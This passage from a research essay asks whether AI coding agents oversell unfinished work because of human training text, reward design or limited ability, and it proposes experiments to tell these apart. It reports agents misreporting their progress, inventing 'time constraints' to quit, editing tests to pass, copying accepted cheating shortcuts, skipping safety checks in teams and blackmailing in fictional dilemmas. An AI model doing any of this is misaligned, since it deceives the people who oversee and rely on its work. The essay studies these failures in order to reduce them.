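The four models' true scores differ by 36 points, but all of them gave themselves a mark in the 80s. A model that always answers "85" will seem overconfident if it does badly and underconfident if it does well. Sol and Opus 5 did notice when one difficult job had gone wrong, but both still estimated their scores at around 70% when the true ones were 7% and 14.5%.

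The wording of the questions may also have affected the ratings. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves as part of the task, based on their "own sense of effort", while Sol and Opus 5 were asked afterwards how well they had done. One reader of the post pointed out that a question like that can imply that something is wrong.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast their running times in a similar way, guessing about an hour and a half for most ProgramBench tasks. In both cases, the models seem to give a typical answer instead of assessing the particular task. They may have learned from text that decent work earns a mark in the 80s, but nobody has tested this.

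### Time constraints that did not exist

The clearest reports of agents inventing deadlines come from Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, in which Opus 4.5 cited nonexistent "time constraints" to AI reviewers. At other times it called the missing parts of a task future work or documented limitations. Greenblatt came to think it was important not to mention or imply any need for speed, because the agent would use this as an excuse. It also used budgets as an excuse, so he thinks setting them higher than he would otherwise want probably helps. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had been looking for a reason to exit, but he doubts it had much insight into its own motives.

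People often use a missed deadline as an excuse, and a model could easily have learned to do the same from tickets and emails. That would explain the agent's wording, but not why it tried to stop.

If reinforcement learning cut off long attempts, as Greenblatt suspects it may have, that alone could make stopping the better choice. Suppose an agent has done most of a task and would score 0.7 if it handed the work in now. Finishing would raise the score to 0.9, but there is a chance q that the attempt will run over the limit and score nothing. The expected score from continuing is:

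0.9 × (1 − q)

This is less than 0.7 when q is above about 22%. Training would then favour stopping in many cases where the agent would probably have had room to finish.

An agent trained this way faced something like a deadline during training, measured in tokens rather than hours, but not in Greenblatt's projects. If it cited "time constraints" in those projects, the excuse would be false there but roughly true of its training tasks. This weakens the case that the agent is imitating human workers, because the phrase also fits its own training.

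Opus 4.5 tended to stop just before its working memory ran out. This also supports the reward explanation, because there is no obvious reason why imitating people would make the number of tokens matter. Opus 4.6 fits this pattern less well, since it tended to stop after 500,000 to 700,000 tokens although it had room for a million. A penalty on length or a lower token limit during training could explain this.

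Agents seem to respond to deadlines that users mention. In an informal experiment, *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency* found that both Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus produced more bugs on one coding task when the instructions stressed a deadline. The deadline didn't change how much time they had, so they may have copied how people work in a hurry, or they may have obeyed a user who seemed to want speed. Playing down the urgency in four different ways improved Sonnet's work, but all four made Opus do worse than it did with neutral instructions, which neither explanation predicts.

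### Sticking with failing plans

People often put more money or effort into a failing project because they have already invested in it, a habit known as escalation of commitment. In a classic experiment, participants were most likely to do this when they had chosen the investment themselves and it had then done badly. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a finance executive who chose one of two company divisions to receive $10 million, learned how that division had performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two.

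The model did the opposite of what people do. It gave an average of $4.65 million to a division that had done badly if it had chosen that division itself, and slightly more, $5.18 million, if a predecessor had. It gave divisions that had done well about $14 million, whoever had chosen them.

In a second study, the model advised a vice president who wanted to put more money into a failing division, and it endorsed the plan in none of 500 trials. But it endorsed moving the money to the other division in only 12.6% of trials, so it may have been rejecting almost any proposal.

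The results changed when two agents discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one agent decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. The 99.2% figure needs checking. The paper lists the average share of money that went to one of the divisions as 0.462 in the first group and 0.992 in the second, but gives an overall average of 0.487, which is impossible for two groups of nearly equal size.

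In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years. The character was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model put 68.95% of a $50 million budget into that division. Barkett and colleagues treat this as escalation, but the stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to support the division. The study did not include a version of the scenario without these pressures for comparison.

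If o4-mini had absorbed escalation from text as a general habit, it should have escalated in the simple version used in the first study, where people reliably do. Instead, it escalated in the last study, when the prompt described someone who would. This fits the idea that models learn many kinds of author and act like whichever one the context suggests. Barkett and colleagues likewise conclude that models do not automatically inherit every human bias from their training data. But they tested only one post-trained model, so their results can't show at which stage of training the model learned either pattern.

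Coding agents seldom receive a life story like that executive's, but Greenblatt saw them hold on to failed work. When he or a reviewer pointed out that an experiment or dataset didn't do what he had asked for, the agent was very reluctant to remove it and would invent a use for it, for example by calling it a control. A person might do this to avoid admitting that the effort was wasted. Greenblatt suspects the agents do it partly to make past work look better and partly because they are generally reluctant to delete things. That reluctance can be sensible when the files may belong to someone else.

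## How the explanations could be tested against each other

Studies of finished models seldom show which stage of training produced a habit. To find out, researchers need experiments in which the explanations predict different results. They could run several of these on open models now, and studies of related habits have already used many of the methods.

### What each account predicts

| Test | Imitation account | Reward account | Limited ability |
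|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | They oversell about as often as people do in similar reports | They seldom oversell | They make mistakes in both directions, and also report failures that did not happen |
| Change across checkpoints | The habit appears in pretraining, and later training keeps or weakens it | The habit grows during reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks | The habit fades as the model becomes more able |
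| How checkable the task is | Overselling is worst where a human boss could not check | Overselling is worst where the grader in training could not check | Overselling is worst where the task is hardest |
| Edited training text | Candid text lowers overselling, even after post-training | Graders that a good summary can fool bring overselling back, whatever the text | Nothing changes unless the text also changes the model's ability |
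| Habits useless for reward | Common | Rare, unless they accompany habits that pay | Errors with no particularly human pattern |

The convergence account makes the same predictions as the reward account.

The imitation and reward explanations both predict more overselling where checking is hard, so a useful test has to compare work that managers can check with work that the AI's graders can check. Suppose an agent arranges an office move. A manager sees at once whether the desks arrived, so employees seldom lie about it, but an AI grader that reads only the agent's summary cannot tell. Now suppose the agent writes a function and says it handles every unusual input. Few managers could check that, but hidden automatic tests could. The imitation explanation predicts more overselling about the function, and the reward explanation predicts more about the move.

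These predictions are tendencies, and a mixed result is quite likely, since text and reward can both contribute.

### One test on every checkpoint

The easiest experiment needs no new training. The Allen Institute released the training data and every intermediate checkpoint for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3*, the release also includes RL-Zero models, which the developers made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on example conversations.

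The difficulty is that base models are poor agents. *How2Everything* (2026) tested how well checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B write instructions for everyday procedures. The score was 10 at the end of pretraining, 22 after mid-training (a shorter stage on selected data that follows the main run) and 27 after post-training. If researchers gave every checkpoint a whole job to do, the early ones would leave far more of it unfinished, and this alone would change how many false reports they wrote. It would be better to supply the work and test only the report:

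1. Write a few hundred work logs in which part of a job is unfinished, such as a log that shows one of four tests failing. Pair each with a log of the same job in which everything succeeded.
2. End each log with the opening words of a status report, in plain text that a base model can continue.
3. Measure the probability that the model gives to a false claim, such as "all tests pass", and to a true one, such as "one test fails".
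4. Exclude any checkpoint that answers the two logs in a pair alike, since it has not understood them.
5. Repeat this for every checkpoint, and note where the rate changes and what the developers changed at that point.
6. Give the later checkpoints real jobs, to find out whether the written test predicts what agents do.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a similar method to study how readily models give in to users. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, each of which follows one model from early pretraining to release. Each checkpoint read a short moral story followed by a verdict the researchers had written for it. In one story, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. A user then disagreed with the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The neutral remark was essential for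 comparison because Olmo 3 7B, at the end of its first pretraining stage, abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time even when the user hadn't challenged it.

Models in different lineages began giving in to opposing opinions at different points in training. In Olmo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 points at the end of the first training stage, and by 59 points after 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers had begun to include instructions and answers. Apertus 8B gave in much less until it was trained on example conversations, while K2-Horizon 3.7B gave in readily from its first public checkpoint. Tests of a single lineage would therefore be a poor basis for a general claim about overselling.

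Huang and Cai also recorded which questions each model gave in on. The questions the base model gave in on did little to predict which ones the finished model would, even where the two gave in about equally often. So if a base model and its finished version both oversold 20% of their reports, the finished version might still have acquired the habit separately. Researchers should check whether the two oversell their reports on the same jobs.

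The choice of test can reverse the result. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, at each training stage of three open models. After training on example conversations, Olmo 3 7B's sycophancy score was lower than the base model's on a test of whether it abandons correct answers (61%, down from 78%), but higher on a test of flattery towards people who ask for advice (84%, up from 53%). The researchers also had to discard incoherent answers from the base models, which often made up further questions instead of responding. Anyone who tests for overselling should choose the measure before seeing the results, or use several.

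Base models have also learned from AI-written text, which further complicates the tests. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Reinforcement learning, which many people had credited with producing the word, left it almost absent in 17 of 18 training runs starting from base models that did not use it, although accuracy on maths problems rose by a median of 43 points. In Olmo 3 7B, the word occurred 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, for which the developers had added reasoning written by other models. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about 12.7 in one RL-Zero model.

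Someone who tested only the released base model, which had already been through mid-training, might have concluded that "wait" came from human writing. A test for overselling therefore needs a checkpoint from before mid-training. Even that checkpoint may also have learned from text written by AI systems, because recent web pages include it. Models trained on text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, avoid most of this problem. EleutherAI's Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, are one example. Their checkpoints are public, but the models are weak by current standards.

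The imitation account would be hard to defend if checkpoints trained almost entirely on human text understood the logs but seldom oversold, and the rate then jumped during reinforcement learning. The reward account would be hard to defend if those early checkpoints oversold as much as the finished model and the rate stayed flat through reinforcement learning, as it did for the biased reasoning that Anthropic traced. However, the early rate can't be used to predict how much reinforcement learning would raise it. *SimHack* (2026) finds that a model's initial rate of reward hacking doesn't by itself determine when hacking takes off, which also depends on factors such as the choice and order of training tasks.

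Researchers could also examine the internal activity of early checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) searched 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B for persona vectors, which are directions in that activity that correspond to character traits. Adding such a vector to the activity pushes the model's writing towards the trait. Finding a vector for overselling in a checkpoint would show that the checkpoint could represent an overseller, but not that it tended to write like one.

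### Candid and original workplace text

The next experiment changes the text. Deleting workplace text from the training data would be simple, but the model would also lose much of what it knows about doing the work. It would then leave more jobs unfinished, and by Bottman and Oblomkov's calculation it would have more to gain from bluffing. Deletion could increase overselling even if the imitation account were right. Rewriting the text keeps most of the technical content:

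1. Start from a checkpoint that has read little AI-written text.
2. Collect workplace documents together with records that show whether they were true, such as a status report with the ticket and the code change that it describes.
3. Have a language model write two new versions of each document. The candid version corrects false claims and mentions work that the author skipped. The neutral version changes the wording about as much but leaves every claim as it was.
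4. Continue pretraining separate copies of the checkpoint on the original, neutral and candid documents, with the same number of tokens and several runs of each.
5. Give all the copies the same post-training, and test them for overselling before and after it.

The rewriter needs the records in the second step because the report alone doesn't show which claims are false. Without them, the rewriter would have to guess where to add doubts, and the model would learn to hedge rather than to report accurately.

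The neutral version is needed because AI rewriting changes style as well as claims. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models revised 300 personal narratives, and even a general request to improve the writing shifted all 13 measured style features in all three models. If a model trained on candid documents differed from one trained on the originals, the rewriter's prose might have caused the difference by making the model write more like an AI assistant. Comparing the candid and neutral versions removes this problem. The versions would also need to contain equally varied text. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese text, the rewritten collections contained more unique tokens than the originals, which makes it harder to attribute differences between the trained models to the rewriting itself.

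The post-training data needs filtering too, because ordinary example conversations might reintroduce the habit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which researchers trained base models on about 47,000 synthetic documents and then on example conversations, after removing any conversations that mentioned known ways of cheating. Overselling would be harder to filter out, because keywords can't identify a false claim that a job is finished.

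If candid text made the base model more candid but post-training erased the difference, the imitation account's fourth premise, that post-training leaves the habits in place, would be false for that kind of post-training. If the difference survived, the text would have had a lasting effect. If there were no difference even before post-training, the result would be ambiguous, because a few billion rewritten tokens might be too few to outweigh the trillions the model had already been trained on.

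### Crossing the text with the grader

To see how text and reward combine, researchers would have to vary both. They could take the models trained on neutral and candid text and train each further, using reinforcement learning on the same jobs, with one of two graders. A foolable grader would read only the agent's summary, while a sound one would compare the summary with the work, so overselling would earn no extra reward. The neutral text can stand in for the original because it contains the same claims.

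Suppose the models oversell 10% of their reports after the original text and 1% after the candid text. By the reweighting formula, a foolable grader might multiply the odds of overselling by 20, while a sound one left them unchanged. The final rates would be:

| | Foolable grader | Sound grader | Difference made by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 69% | 10% | 59 points |
| Candid text | 17% | 1% | 16 points |
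| Difference made by the text | 52 points | 9 points | |

The text changes the rate of overselling by 52 percentage points under the foolable grader and by only 9 under the sound one. Yet in both columns the original text multiplies the odds of overselling by 11, which adds 2.4 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). The effect looks smaller under the sound grader only because a rate of 10% can fall by at most 10 points.

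For this reason, the share of overselling due to text has no single value. Overselling falls by 68 points from the worst cell to the best. Changing the text accounts for 52 of those points (76%) if it is done before repairing the grader, but only 9 (13%) if it is done afterward. In log-odds the order makes no difference, and the text accounts for 2.4 of the total change of 5.4, or 44%. But this figure describes one pair of texts and one pair of graders. It would be lower with a grader that was easier to fool or a less thorough rewriting of the text.

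The experiment can still count against either account. If the two rows came out alike, the text would not matter, and if the two columns came out alike, the grader would not. If the text had a large effect in log-odds under the sound grader and almost none under the foolable one, reinforcement learning would be erasing the differences the models started with. But measuring low rates takes many trials. If 10 of 1,000 reports were oversold, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

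*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training text and the grader jointly contribute to cheating. The experiment gave models a number puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by editing the test or the puzzle itself. The reward depended only on whether the test passed. Six of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning did not learn to cheat.

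The researchers then trained the resistant models on about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Two of the models cheated in over 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation, but Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to cheat. The models almost never cheated after training on the examples but before the reinforcement learning, so neither the examples nor the flawed reward had much effect alone. The examples came from another AI system and showed cheating on the same puzzle, so they were a much more direct lesson than an inflated status report would be.

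How a model cheats may also indicate where it learned to cheat. One model that had read the examples cheated almost exclusively by editing the test, while a model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone always altered the puzzle. Researchers could apply this to the overselling experiment by giving the inflated reports a harmless peculiarity, such as an unusual name for unfinished work. If agents trained with a foolable grader repeated that peculiarity when they oversold their work, the reports would have shaped at least the way they oversell.

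Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, came closer to the full design. They compared Llama 3.3 70B with and without training on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning on coding problems that either allowed cheating or had the loopholes closed. The researchers hoped the documents would let the model learn to cheat without also behaving worse in unrelated situations. The model's questionnaire answers suggested that the documents had worked. But after reinforcement learning with the loopholes open, its average misconduct score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without them. Researchers therefore can't assume that a change in a model's stated views will carry over to what it does after further training.

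These documents excused cheating, so the result doesn't show what candid reports would do. Jose and Stastny also began with a model that had already been through post-training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) explains why earlier reinforcement learning can interfere with such experiments, and uses models from late 2024, the last before training with automatic checks became standard. Starting before mid-training would be cleaner but may be impractical, since Kou and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B solved 0.1% of a set of maths problems before mid-training and 36% after it. To get a capable model without other models' habits, researchers might have to repeat mid-training with human-written material.

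### Tracing outputs to training documents

Researchers can also start from an oversold report and look for training documents that may have influenced it, which doesn't require training new models. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace finds long passages in the training data of its OLMo models that match a model's output word for word, and displays the documents that contain them. This could show where an agent might have picked up a phrase such as "additive approach". It is much less useful for tracing a habit such as overclaiming, because "All tests pass" has the same wording whether it is true or false. A match also doesn't show that the document caused the output.

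Influence functions address causes more directly. They estimate how the probability of an output y would change if a document d had counted slightly more in training:

influence of d on y ≈ ∇log p(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d)

Here ∇log p(d) is the direction in which moving the model's parameters makes the document more likely, and ∇log p(y) is the same for the output. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the extra weight on the document into the resulting change in the parameters. A positive result means more weight on the document would have made the output more likely.

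For overselling, researchers could take one work log and calculate how much each training document influences a model to write a false report of it, then subtract the document's influence on an honest report. This would cancel out the influence of documents that only teach a model to write status reports. Researchers could then add up the differences for each type of text, such as human status reports, published criticism of bad work, and AI-written examples. If AI-written text had by far the largest total, that would weaken the idea that models learned overselling from people. If criticism of overselling made false reports more likely, that would support the suggestion that a model can learn a habit from text that condemns it.

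The method has two serious limits. It estimates the effect of a small change in a document's weight in training, which may be very different from the effect of removing a whole class of documents. It also ranks documents, so some will always come first, even if reinforcement learning made the habit common. To confirm a result, researchers would have to retrain the model without the highest-ranked documents.

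Attempts to trace a behaviour to its training data can be inconclusive, as work on sycophancy shows. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's activity that corresponded to sycophancy, and scored the training datasets by how strongly they activated it. The highest-scoring datasets were all example conversations, but the researchers warn that such scores do not establish a cause. In their tests, Olmo 3's sycophancy also rose by two to four points during training on pairs of better and worse answers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searched those pairs for the source, but an AI judge found little sign of sycophancy in them, and removing 30,000 flagged pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

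In most of the pairs, the better answer came from a large model and the worse one from a small model, so the preference for sycophancy may have been a side effect of preferring the large model's answers. Whatever the cause, a model can pick up a habit from data in which inspectors can hardly find it. Failing to find overselling in workplace text would therefore not completely rule out that text as a source of the habit.

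### Agents copy their surroundings

All these experiments assume that an agent's habits come from its training, but agents also pick up habits from what is in their context. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a wrong test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions prohibited code tailored to the tests and required them to report any task they could not complete.

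Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a record of their colleagues' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Among those who saw a colleague's shortcut labelled accepted, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those who saw only legitimate work.

These two figures seem to come from live teams, where the agents who saw a shortcut may also have had problems that made one more likely. Vaid therefore also planted records. Adding one accepted shortcut raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted shortcut.

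Vaid gives two explanations. The first is that agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission to cheat. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 were led to cheat by one sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, although their instructions still prohibited cheating. The second is that the record showed agents how to cheat, because it included working code that passed a test that code written without cheating could not pass. Permission cannot easily explain why most agents copied a shortcut even when the record marked it as rejected.

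The size of the effect depends on the set-up. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) randomly assigned colleagues to agents. In teams without monitoring, agents cheated 70.0% of the time when the colleague cheated, 64.3% when it stayed silent and 59.0% when it behaved honestly. Many cheated even with an honest colleague, so a bad example had less room to raise the rate. Some agents described cheating as "the team norm". They may have based this on the example the experiment gave them, even though it sounds like something an employee would say.

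An agent's surroundings can also lead it to skip checks when no colleague sets a bad example. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, they built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Opus 4.6 it was about 35 points lower, and with Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about one point.

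Agents in a team were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients or try to correct it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from the study of human groups for when each member leaves a problem to the others. They note that it can also be a sensible way to follow instructions, because each programmer was told to build one part. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. The three behaviours explained the gap much less consistently in that task.

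A single agent and a team member had the same training text and the same reinforcement learning, so the difference between them must come at least partly from the situation. Training can still determine how a model responds to a situation, as the contrast between gpt-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5.5 suggests. Experiments on overselling must therefore put every model in the same surroundings. An agent might skip tests because the codebase it received has hardly any, and researchers who didn't vary the codebase could mistake this for a habit from pretraining.

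Vaid's follow-up gives a way to tell the two explanations apart. After seeing an accepted shortcut, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A habit that mostly disappears when the conversation ends came mainly from the surroundings, while one that returns in every fresh session must come from training or the standing instructions.

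### What the answers would change in practice

If text is a major cause, developers could rewrite inflated reports, add candid ones, or train the model on documents about how it should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such documents can work. It examines why earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. The researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

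That reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it did not test whether the benefit would last if the grader rewarded bad conduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack on tasks that encourage it. Jose and Stastny cite Korbak and colleagues, who found that the effects of similar training often did not last through further post-training.

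The content of the examples also mattered. Training on examples in which the assistant avoided misconduct lowered the average misconduct rate across three dilemmas only from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also explained its values lowered the rate to about 3%. To reduce overselling, developers might therefore do better to train on reports that explain why a skipped test matters to the reader than on reports that only list it.

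In this work, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was falling back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. A simple test on finished models would be to give an agent the same job under several names and compare its reports. More overselling under unfamiliar names would suggest that the habit comes from pretraining, though the name might also affect how closely the model follows its instructions.

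If graders are the main cause, developers would have to spend money on checking the agent's work. They could compare each closing summary with the files, run tests that the agent cannot see, and give partial credit for an honest account of unfinished work. This costs far more than editing documents because someone has to do it for every kind of task. For some tasks, a reliable check may not exist. Candid text could still help in those cases. In the illustrative table, it lowers overselling from 69% to 17% even when the grader can be fooled.

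Companies that only use the models can change neither, but they can change the conditions the models work in. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A warning from an honest colleague in the team chat also helped, mostly if it came before the system had accepted a shortcut. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the shortcut was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. In the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, reviews by other agents and a group chat did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's files, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.
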